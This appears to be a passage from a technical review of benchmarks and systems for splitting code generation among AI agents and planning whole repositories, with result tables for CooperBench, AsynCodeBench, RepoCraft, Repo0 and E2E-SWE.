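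Newer models are much better at related tasks. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a system that verified 92.7% of DafnyBench. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks about systems written in Rust, while OpenAI's o4-mini completed at most 41%. On the first version of DafnyCOMP, o4-mini scored 0.67%. Nobody seems to have published DafnyCOMP results for the strongest models of 2026, which may well do far better than 2%, particularly with the verifier's feedback.

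### Two agents working on one program

Khatua and colleagues tested whether AI agents can avoid such clashes by talking to each other. Their benchmark, CooperBench, has 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is to add two small features, of about 50 changed lines each, to the same code. Either one agent adds both features, or two agents add one each in separate copies of the project and can message each other at any time. Software then merges the two agents' changes, and the result must pass the tests for both features.

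| Model | One agent | Two agents | Two agents, no messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |

Two agents did far worse than one, and messaging each other didn't help, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when both agents change the same lines, but agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

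One pair of agents was extending a function that groups items in Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option and the other a `reverse` option. They exchanged ten messages, mainly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. It should have been off, as the first agent had mentioned, but neither agent checked.

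Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what the other was doing but didn't take it into account. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent didn't answer a question.

A smaller experiment, with 46 tasks, suggests that adding agents lowers the success rate, which fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature that had to work, some of this drop would be expected. A 69% success rate for two features implies about 83% for each one, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four, both higher than the actual rates.

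However, CooperBench is a harsh test of splitting work. Its tasks deliberately use features that overlap, and in 77% of them even the reference solutions conflict. The agents also had no shared plan, whereas a system such as Parsel at least sets out in advance what each function does.

Working in pairs hurt later agents' results less. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun with GPT-5.5. One agent solved 56% of the tasks, and two agents with access to each other's changes solved 51%. The pair was only slightly faster, with a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent. In about a third of cases, both agents submitted the same code, which often included only one of the features. In 72% of the pair's failures, no tests ran because the merged code didn't load or the changes couldn't be applied.

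### The same split, organised in different ways

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AsynCodeBench*, come closer to testing decomposition, because they fix the division of work in advance. They took 19 tasks from real projects, divided each among two to four agents with their own files, and listed 52 dependencies in which one agent's code relies on another's. Ten open models, with up to 284 billion parameters, did every task in five ways. The averages were:

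| Organisation | Tests passed | Dependencies satisfied | Tasks fully solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent does everything | 51.0% | 27.4% | 21.6% |
| Several agents, one after another | 47.9% | 22.7% | 13.2% |
| Several agents at once, unable to see each other's work | 41.9% | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| The same, with a manager who can't edit code | 48.0% | 18.8% | 13.2% |
| The same, with a manager who can edit code | 57.4% | 31.3% | 21.1% |

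Dividing the work among agents lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 21.6% to 13.2%, even though each agent could build on the finished code of those before it. Having the agents work at the same time lowered it further, to 8.4%. The drop from 13.2% to 8.4% is good evidence that isolating the agents hurts their results, since the models, the tasks and the division of work were the same.

A manager that could repair the code recovered nearly all of the loss. But managers could see the list of dependencies and the results of the checks on them, which the single agent couldn't. With this information and the extra computation, the managed teams passed more tests than the single agent but fully solved about as many tasks.

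Zhang and colleagues stress that high test scores can hide broken dependencies. With the manager agent that couldn't edit code, 17% of attempts passed at least 80% of the tests but satisfied fewer than half of the dependencies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because every passing test adds to the test score, while a dependency counts only if all its checks (about four) pass. The same mismatch appeared in 13% of the single agent's attempts, so most of it isn't due to splitting the work.

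The averages also hide large differences between models. Six of the ten passed more tests with their best form of teamwork than alone. Two of the strongest, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each passed 93.6% of tests alone and did worse in every kind of team, reaching at most 86.7% and 89.9% respectively.

### What helps, and what does it cost?

The easiest remedy is to give each part a typed signature. If the plan states that `students` is a dictionary from numbers to names, a type checker can reject the version that uses a list, even before the program runs. Parts that match the types remain interchangeable, so recombination still works. Types wouldn't catch the sorting error in `median`, though, or a mix-up of seconds and milliseconds when both are plain numbers.

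Chacón Sartori's experiment gives a rough idea of how well such checks work. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the methods of a class. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. A simple program then compared the structure of the two halves without running them. When the copies had only the method signatures, the program flagged 67% of the classes that went on to fail, and 97% of its warnings were right. When they had full descriptions, it caught 56% of the failures, and more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The full descriptions had removed many of the obvious clashes and left ones that are harder to detect, such as two dictionaries with different key names.

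Fixing the shared data structures in advance had a measurable effect in the same experiment. These are the average shares of tests passed with full descriptions, depending on whether the agents could see the constructor that sets up the data:

| | Constructor hidden | Constructor visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 81% | 88% |
| Two agents | 59% | 71% |

Showing both agents the constructor raised their score by about 12 points, but they remained 18 points behind a single agent. Much of the remaining gap may come from the opposing instructions about lists and dictionaries, which exaggerate the disagreements that would arise naturally. With the constructor hidden, the two agents' score fell from 59% to 25% when Chacón Sartori cut the detailed descriptions to bare signatures.

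Fixing the form of the data in advance keeps the parts interchangeable, but somebody has to choose that form before any of the methods exist. If the choice is bad, every version of every part is built on it.

Contracts can specify conditions that types leave out. A program can check these conditions as it runs, without a proof, and stop with an error when one fails. For example, `median` could check that the list it received is unchanged when it finishes. A failed check also shows which side of an interface is at fault. The parts stay mostly independent, since a contract restricts only what other parts rely on, but DafnyCOMP shows that good contracts are difficult to write.

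Contracts in plain language are easier to write, but how well they work depends on the model. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) had models search for memory errors in C programs, using a written summary of each function in place of its code. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries cut false alarms on one set of programs from 153 to 96 without hiding any errors. For a version of Qwen3.5 27B, false alarms rose from 63 to 137. If a summary leaves out a condition, everything that relies on it can go wrong.

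Integration tests, which run several parts together, can catch any of the mismatches above that they happen to trigger. Recombination depends on such tests, and they can also guide agents as they work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which a manager maps the dependencies between files, adds stubs where needed, and assigns work in dependency order. Each agent must run the relevant tests before the manager merges its code. On a benchmark of writing complete Python libraries, this system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 53.1% to 59.1% and MiniMax 2.5's from 42.3% to 57.0%.

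Using four agents raised Claude's cost more than fourfold, and the work took 26 minutes instead of 12, even though the agents worked in parallel. Doubling a single agent's step limit brought little improvement, so the extra steps alone don't explain the gain. A stricter comparison would be to run the single agent four times from scratch and use the tests to pick the best result, at about the same cost.

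Testing parts together also means that some have to wait for others. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), agents declare which code they intend to change, and the system makes them take turns if their plans overlap. On six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, agents working freely in parallel succeeded on two. The strict version of the system succeeded on all six, but it made every pair take turns. A baseline that ran every pair in sequence succeeded on only four, and a looser version of the system, which let half of the pairs start in parallel, succeeded on three. Six pairs are too few to rank the methods.

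The strongest evidence is for a final pass by a model that sees all the code. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, allowing the manager to edit code raised the share of fully solved tasks from 13.2% to 21.1%. In the GPT-5.5 rerun of CooperBench, a team in which one agent combined both agents' work solved 61% of the tasks, five percentage points more than a single agent. FunCoder does something similar on a smaller scale by rewriting each parent function after its helpers are written.

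This remedy gives up the most independence. The final writer has to read the whole program, so it must fit into one model's working context. Once the writer has adjusted the parts to each other, they no longer combine freely with other versions. The work also takes longer. In the GPT-5.5 teams, the agent in charge typically needed another two minutes after its partner had finished, about as long as the partner had worked in total.

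Splitting the work can be pointless if a final agent has the full description. In another of Chacón Sartori's experiments, a third agent received two incompatible halves of a class. With only bare signatures, it brought the score to 53%, and adding a list of the conflicts between the halves made no difference. With the full description of the class, it reached 88.9%, but a single agent that wrote the whole class from the same description, without the halves, scored 88.3%.

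## Does planning by hierarchy help to build whole repositories?

A final writer can read all the code only if the project fits into one model's context, and large projects may not. Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has about 592,000 tokens of code, and sympy, a library for algebra, has 2.3 million. When *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, the providers allowed at most 128,000 tokens of output per request.

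No model can write such a project in one pass, so the alternative to a planned hierarchy is a single coding agent that writes, runs and revises files in a loop. The agent produces the files through separate requests, but it can open anything it has already written, which avoids much of the isolation that hurt Parsel. It can also make and revise its own plan. At this scale, the question is therefore whether it helps to impose a plan, with levels such as modules, files and functions, before coding starts.

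### Role-playing teams and CodeS

The first systems for this task copied the organisation of a software company. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023, copies of a model play different roles. ChatDev's roles design, code and test the software through conversation. MetaGPT's product manager, architect and engineers follow standard procedures and hand each other structured documents. CodeS (2024) still divides the work into levels, but without roles. It first sketches the repository as a tree of files, then the contents of each file, and finally fills in the functions.

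Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTeam*, ran all three on one recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, alongside a system of their own. In CodeTeam, four "architects" each draft a design, and another copy of the model picks one and turns it into a contract that lists every file with its public functions and dependencies. "Developers" then write the files in dependency order and see only summaries of the files they rely on. A tester writes temporary tests and sends failures back for repair, at most three times. These are the results on the 104 projects of NL2Repo-Bench:

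| System | Model calls | Tokens written | Tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 1 | 8,000 | 33.3% |
| AutoGPT (one agent in a loop) | 24 | 67,000 | 38.9% |
| ChatDev | 16 | 48,000 | 39.5% |
| MetaGPT | 18 | 55,000 | 40.7% |
| CodeS | 14 | 51,000 | 43.3% |
| Coordinator with workers | 40 | 185,000 | 46.6% |
| CodeTeam | 44 | 201,000 | 48.2% |

The single pass had little chance of producing a whole repository, because each call could produce at most 8,192 tokens, enough for roughly 800 lines. The typical answer used nearly all of those tokens, and three quarters of the original projects have more than 1,500 lines.

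Much of CodeTeam's lead over the other systems came from using more computing time. When a single agent got about as much computing time, it passed 45.8% of the tests, about 2.5 percentage points less than CodeTeam, and CodeS passed 46.1%. No system passed every test for any project in 520 attempts.

Wang and colleagues also removed pieces of CodeTeam one at a time on 24 of the projects, using a version that could look up the designs of existing software and passed 55.0% of the tests. The score fell by 7.2 points without testing and repair, by 5.3 without the design contract, and by 3.4 when the developers no longer received updates about changed interfaces. Only the first loss was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Fixing the number of developers, or having them all work in one copy of the project, made almost no difference. So how the developers are organised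 seems to matter less than tests and current information about interfaces.

Planning also contributed less than testing and diagnosis in *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a system that translates repositories into another programming language. Removing the planner lowered test results by 25.3%, while removing the agent that ran tests and diagnosed failures lowered them by 30.3%.

### How ZeroRepo plans a repository

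The strongest claims for hierarchy come from *RPG*, in which a group based mainly at Microsoft introduced ZeroRepo. The group objected to prose plans because they are ambiguous and tend to drift as a project grows. ZeroRepo instead keeps its plan in a Repository Planning Graph, a data structure that software can search and update. Each node in the graph represents both something the project should do and the folder, file, class or function that will do it. The links show which data pass from one part to another and which parts must exist first.

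ZeroRepo plans the features first. It draws on the EpiCoder Feature Tree, an existing catalogue of about 1.5 million software capabilities arranged by topic. For 30 rounds, it retrieves entries close to the user's request and also samples unvisited branches, which may include useful features that the request didn't mention. A language model filters the candidates, then regroups the chosen features to suit the project. In a machine-learning library, for example, it moves `silhouette_score`, which measures how well data fall into clusters, from the clustering algorithms to an evaluation module.

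Next, ZeroRepo gives each module a folder and assigns its features to files. It then decides what data the modules exchange, such as an array of training data that goes from the loading module to the algorithms, and puts the files within each module in order. If several parts handle the same kind of data, it defines a shared data structure or a base class, which is a common template that related classes must follow. Only then does it settle the individual functions and classes, grouping features that depend on each other. Part of the resulting plan might look like this, with some names filled in:

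```
data_loading/               sends training arrays to algos/
    load_data.py            class DataLoader: load_json, load_csv
    preprocess.py           needs load_data.py
algos/                      sends predictions to eval/
    base.py                 class BaseEstimator: fit, predict
    linear_models.py        class ElasticNet, follows BaseEstimator
eval/
    cluster_metrics.py      silhouette_score
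```

Fixing `BaseEstimator` early is a remedy for interface errors, since every algorithm must then accept data and return predictions in the same way.

ZeroRepo writes the code in dependency order, so `DataLoader` exists before anything that uses it. For each function or class, it first writes unit tests from the description, then writes the code and debugs it for up to eight rounds. It adds the code to the project only if the tests pass. If a finished function changes later, regression tests check that it still works as before. Integration tests check that the modules pass data to each other as planned. When a test fails, the model votes five times on whether the fault lies in the code or in the test and its environment.

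Unlike Parsel, ZeroRepo can search the finished code while it writes the next function, and it doesn't recombine independent versions of the parts. It therefore relies on the plan to produce one set of parts that fit together, and on tests to show where they don't.

### What did RepoCraft measure?

The same group built RepoCraft from six disguised Python projects to test planning. The agent builds each project from only a general description. Coverage is the share of the original's feature categories in which the new project has at least one feature. Accuracy is measured on 1,052 tasks based on the original tests. For each task, OpenAI's o3-mini looks for a matching function in the new project, votes on whether it does the right job, and adapts the original test to run on it.

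These are the averages over the six projects:

| System | Model | Coverage | Tests passed | Lines of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo | Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% | 36,941 |
| Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.2% | 33.9% | 10,587 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.0% | 14.5% | 1,485 |
| Codex CLI | o3 pro | 28.4% | 11.0% | 612 |
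| OpenHands | o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% | 292 |
| ChatDev | o3-mini | 18.3% | 2.6% | 410 |
| MetaGPT | o3-mini | 16.6% | 4.5% | 225 |
| Original projects | – | – | 81.0% | 97,820 |

With o3-mini, ZeroRepo beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 27.3 points in coverage and 35.8 points in tests passed. It passed 69.7% of the tests, against a ceiling of 81.0%, which is what the original projects scored under the same procedure. ZeroRepo reportedly wrote 3.9 times as much code as Claude Code, but that figure comes from the less accurate run with Qwen3-Coder. The run with o3-mini produced about 2.3 times as many lines as Claude Code.

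One weakness is that o3-mini judged projects it had written. When people judged instead, ZeroRepo passed 62% of the tests and Claude Code 33%, a gap a little smaller than under o3-mini's judging but still large.

ZeroRepo led partly because it built more and partly because more of what it built worked. Judged by vote, ZeroRepo's projects had a suitable function for 75.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code's had one for 52.5%. Where such a function existed, it passed the test about 93% of the time for ZeroRepo and 65% for Claude Code. If Claude Code had built as much as ZeroRepo without becoming more reliable, it would have passed about 48% of the tests. By this rough calculation, building more accounts for 14 or 15 points of the 36-point lead, and correctness accounts for the rest.

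### Where did ZeroRepo's lead come from?

The catalogue of 1.5 million features is an obvious suspect, because it supplies ideas that the other systems had to think of themselves. An experiment on the scikit-learn counterpart suggests that it played a minor part:

| System, after 30 rounds | Coverage | Lines of code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 59.6% | 3,559 |
| ZeroRepo without the catalogue | 87.2% | 25,202 |
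| ZeroRepo with the catalogue | 95.7% | 31,596 |

About three quarters of the lead in coverage remained without the catalogue, and after ten more rounds the version without it reached 97.9% coverage. But the experiment covers a single project, surely well represented in o3-mini's training data, and it measures how much ZeroRepo built, not whether the code worked.

Computation is harder to rule out as an explanation for ZeroRepo's higher correctness. Every system had 30 rounds, but they were used differently. The other agents were prompted in each round to propose or implement features, while ZeroRepo used its 30 rounds to choose features and then wrote the code in a separate stage, with up to eight debugging rounds for each function. Its plans averaged more than 1,100 features. The extra tests and repairs probably explain much of the higher correctness, given how much testing and repair contributed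 in CodeTeam.

The plan did at least keep the model working. With OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, o3-mini wrote an average of 292 lines per project, and Codex CLI stopped adding features after four or five rounds. An agent that stops after a few hundred lines lacks a list of things still to do, which ZeroRepo had at great length. Its problem isn't that its functions don't fit together. A fairer comparison would give the model a flat list of the same thousand features to write one after another with the same tests, which would show how much the plan's levels and links add.

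There is some direct evidence that the links are useful. To find the right place in its own code, ZeroRepo needed an average of 6.2 steps with the graph and 13.3 without it during integration testing, and 5.8 against 8.5 during debugging. The graph also controls how the model divides the program. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a follow-up that rebuilt scikit-learn from its graph, removing the details of individual functions raised the number of classes from 524 to 815. When the file structure was missing too, the model gathered related features into fewer, larger modules. Neither result shows that the graph makes the program work better.

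These results are good evidence that a persistent plan with tests for every part helps, at least with the models of 2025. They provide less evidence about the effect of the hierarchy by itself.

### Does it help to revise the plan?

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) object in *Repo0* that ZeroRepo plans the structure once and then treats it as correct. In real projects, coding often reveals that one component does too many jobs or that two components do the same job. The same objection motivated FunCoder, and *Repo0* applies it to whole repositories.

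Repo0 keeps two graphs. One divides the requirements into smaller ones and links those that belong together. The other contains the components that will become code and the dependencies between them. A separate record shows which components serve which requirements. For the counterpart of statsmodels, a statistics library, Repo0 found 39 main requirements, divided them into 92 smaller ones and assigned these to 86 components.

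Two measures then decide which components to change. Cohesion is the share of possible links between a component's requirements that actually exist. If a component serves $n$ requirements with $E$ links among them, its cohesion is

$$\frac{E}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A component with four requirements has six possible links. If only three exist, its cohesion is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so Repo0 considers splitting it. Coupling measures how far the requirements of two components, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

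$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If one component serves four requirements and another serves the same four plus a fifth, their coupling is 4/5. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the pair is a candidate for merging if their requirements also have enough links between them. A language model makes the final decision, because some overlap is legitimate. Repo0 recalculates both measures after each round and stops when nothing is left to split or merge.

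At that point Repo0 stops changing the structure and starts coding. Failed tests can still lead it to correct a component's description, but not to split or merge components. Its plan is therefore more carefully checked than ZeroRepo's, but the objection raised in its own paper still largely applies, since nothing learned from the code can change the architecture.

The comparison with ZeroRepo is a useful one all the same, because each method planned the structure in its own way and then used the same procedure for writing, testing and repairing code. Chen and colleagues also removed hints about structure from the RepoCraft descriptions. These are the shares of tests passed on three of the six projects, with mini-SWE-agent as a simple agent without a planning stage:

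| Model | Method | requests | statsmodels | django |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | mini-SWE-agent | 4.1% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | ZeroRepo's graph | 31.5% | 77.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Repo0 | 51.0% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 21.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | ZeroRepo's graph | 61.6% | 39.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Repo0 | 78.1% | 69.0% | 74.1% |

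Repo0 won every comparison with ZeroRepo's graph, by 8 to 30 points. With DeepSeek V3.2, generating each project with Repo0 cost between $12 and $28. Using ZeroRepo's graph instead cost $9 and $36 more on the first two projects and $9 less on django, so Repo0's lead didn't generally come from spending more. These comparisons are better evidence that a good plan helps than RepoCraft's original results, where the systems also differed in their models, tests and budgets.

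The splitting and merging account for part of the gain. With GPT-5 mini, Repo0 passed 70% of the tests on average across the three projects, compared with 59% when it kept its first design and 52% when it used ZeroRepo's graph. Writing the components in dependency order made no difference on requests, the smallest project, but raised the score on statsmodels by 30 points.

The size of these effects is uncertain because some of the published figures disagree. For django, Repo0 covers 80.5% of the categories in the main results but 87.5% in the ablation. If the first figure is right, the version without restructuring did slightly better, at 81.6%. For statsmodels, the version that kept its first design passed 73.5% of the tests in one place and 81.9% in another, so the benefit of restructuring could be 12 points or less than four.

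The Repo0 experiments also suggest that too much planning can make results worse. Chen and colleagues let the model restructure the components freely, without the two measures, for one, three or five rounds. Every version did worse than Repo0, and coverage and accuracy fell with more rounds because the model kept dividing the project into smaller pieces. DecompRL's plans shrank during training, but a model without that training seems to expand its plan when it is free to revise it.

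### Can cheaper models write the parts?

A plan could also save money if a strong model is needed only for the planning. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this on machine-learning research. The system turns a paper into a structured specification that lists the algorithms, interfaces, settings and evaluation procedures, with references to the source. Claude Opus 4.6 divides the work into subtasks. Copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the code for these, in parallel where possible, and Opus checks that the pieces match before joining them. When the program fails, Sonnet repairs only the faulty part.

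The main test was PaperBench, in which an agent has to rebuild the code and experiments of 20 research papers, and a language model grades the result against thousands of small criteria.

| System | Model | Score | Cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6 | $4.90 |
| IterAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4 | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7 | $12.20 |
| CLEAR | GLM-5 | 26.4 | $11.95 |
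| CLEAR | Opus and Sonnet | 29.9 | $7.91 |
| CLEAR without the specification | Opus and Sonnet | 24.1 | $10.08 |

When CLEAR and AiScientist, an existing research agent, both ran on GLM-5, CLEAR cost about the same and scored seven points lower. Liu and colleagues emphasise another comparison, in which CLEAR cost 35% less and scored only four points lower, but the two systems used different models. The saving may therefore come more from the choice of models than from CLEAR's division of labour.

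The results don't show whether combining a strong model with a cheap one is worthwhile. Replacing Opus and Sonnet with GLM-5 removed the mixture but also changed both models. A fair test would compare the mixture with Opus alone and Sonnet alone, using the same specification each time.

The evidence for the specification is better, since removing it while keeping the same models lowered the score by 5.7 points and raised the cost. The agent used about 50% more tokens, perhaps because it had to keep returning to the paper to work out what to build. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 data-science competitions, CLEAR won medals in 77.3% and AiScientist in 81.8%.

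### Can current agents do without an imposed plan?

Claude Code lost on RepoCraft when running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025. Newer models build much more with very simple agents. E2E-SWE, a benchmark published by Ding and colleagues at Meta in October 2026, has 186 projects in 11 programming languages. Each project's description states what the program must do and leaves its internal structure to the agent. The agent is much like mini-SWE-agent, with added tools for editing long files and submitting its work, and has no planning stage. A project counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test.

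Claude Opus 5 solved 67.7% of the projects, Claude Fable 5 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in 2026, solved 22.6% with the same agent. The original projects have a median of about 7,400 lines, nearly three times as many as the requests library. On requests, a similar agent with GPT-5 mini passed 4% of the tests. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but a better model has clearly made up for much of what an imposed plan used to provide.

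One reason is that strong models plan on their own. For 11 of the 13 models that Ding and colleagues tested, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 steps, in tasks that took dozens or hundreds of steps. Fable 5 did about half of its reasoning in one step, usually the second. The models then spend the remaining steps writing, testing and revising. Unlike ZeroRepo, they can change any part of their design when they find a problem while coding.

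Memory of the original projects doesn't explain the high scores. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 projects where more than half of the 12-token sequences in the generated code also appeared in the original. But Fable 5 did no better on those projects than on the others, and Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 scored between 5 and 10 points higher on them. GPT-5.6 Sol had no project with that much overlap.

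Scores on NL2Repo-Bench have risen too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in December 2025, passing 40.2% of tests. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 56.8%, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026). The choice of coding agent mattered far less in the original experiments, where Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three different agents. None of the three imposed a hierarchy like ZeroRepo's, so this shows only that ordinary agents perform similarly.

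Training can also replace some of the planning components. *From Repositories to Training Environments* trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a stronger model's successful attempts at building projects from scratch. Its score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 23.8% to 46.4% without a separate planner. That is close to the 48.2% that CodeTeam reached with its architects, contract and testers, although CodeTeam used a different model.

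The evidence that planning still helps these agents is mostly indirect. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, models that used the agent's to-do list more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. But the correlation covers only nine models, and better models may be more likely to keep a list. GPT-5 devoted the largest share of its actions to the list but scored only 21.7%, mainly because it kept stopping to wait for a reply from the user.

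NL2Repo-Bench is also a poor test of planning, because its requirements document supplies much of the plan, including the expected directory structure and descriptions of the functions and classes that the tests use. The class skeletons in ClassEval do the same. Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark GPT-6 Astra nearly completed, also specified the interfaces along with the requirements. E2E-SWE leaves more of the design open, though it still states every behaviour that the tests check. RepoCraft leaves the most open, since the agent has to decide what a statistics library should contain before deciding how to build it.

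Nobody seems to have run the strongest agents of 2026 on RepoCraft, with and without ZeroRepo's graph or Repo0's. The gap has probably narrowed for projects of a few thousand lines with a clear description, where an agent can keep all its work in context. In E2E-SWE, no attempt reached the context limit of one million tokens, so even the largest projects didn't force the agent to drop earlier work from its context. The code of sympy, at 2.3 million tokens, wouldn't fit within that limit. For a project of that size, an agent needs a record of the project's structure outside its context, and a searchable graph is a plausible form for one.
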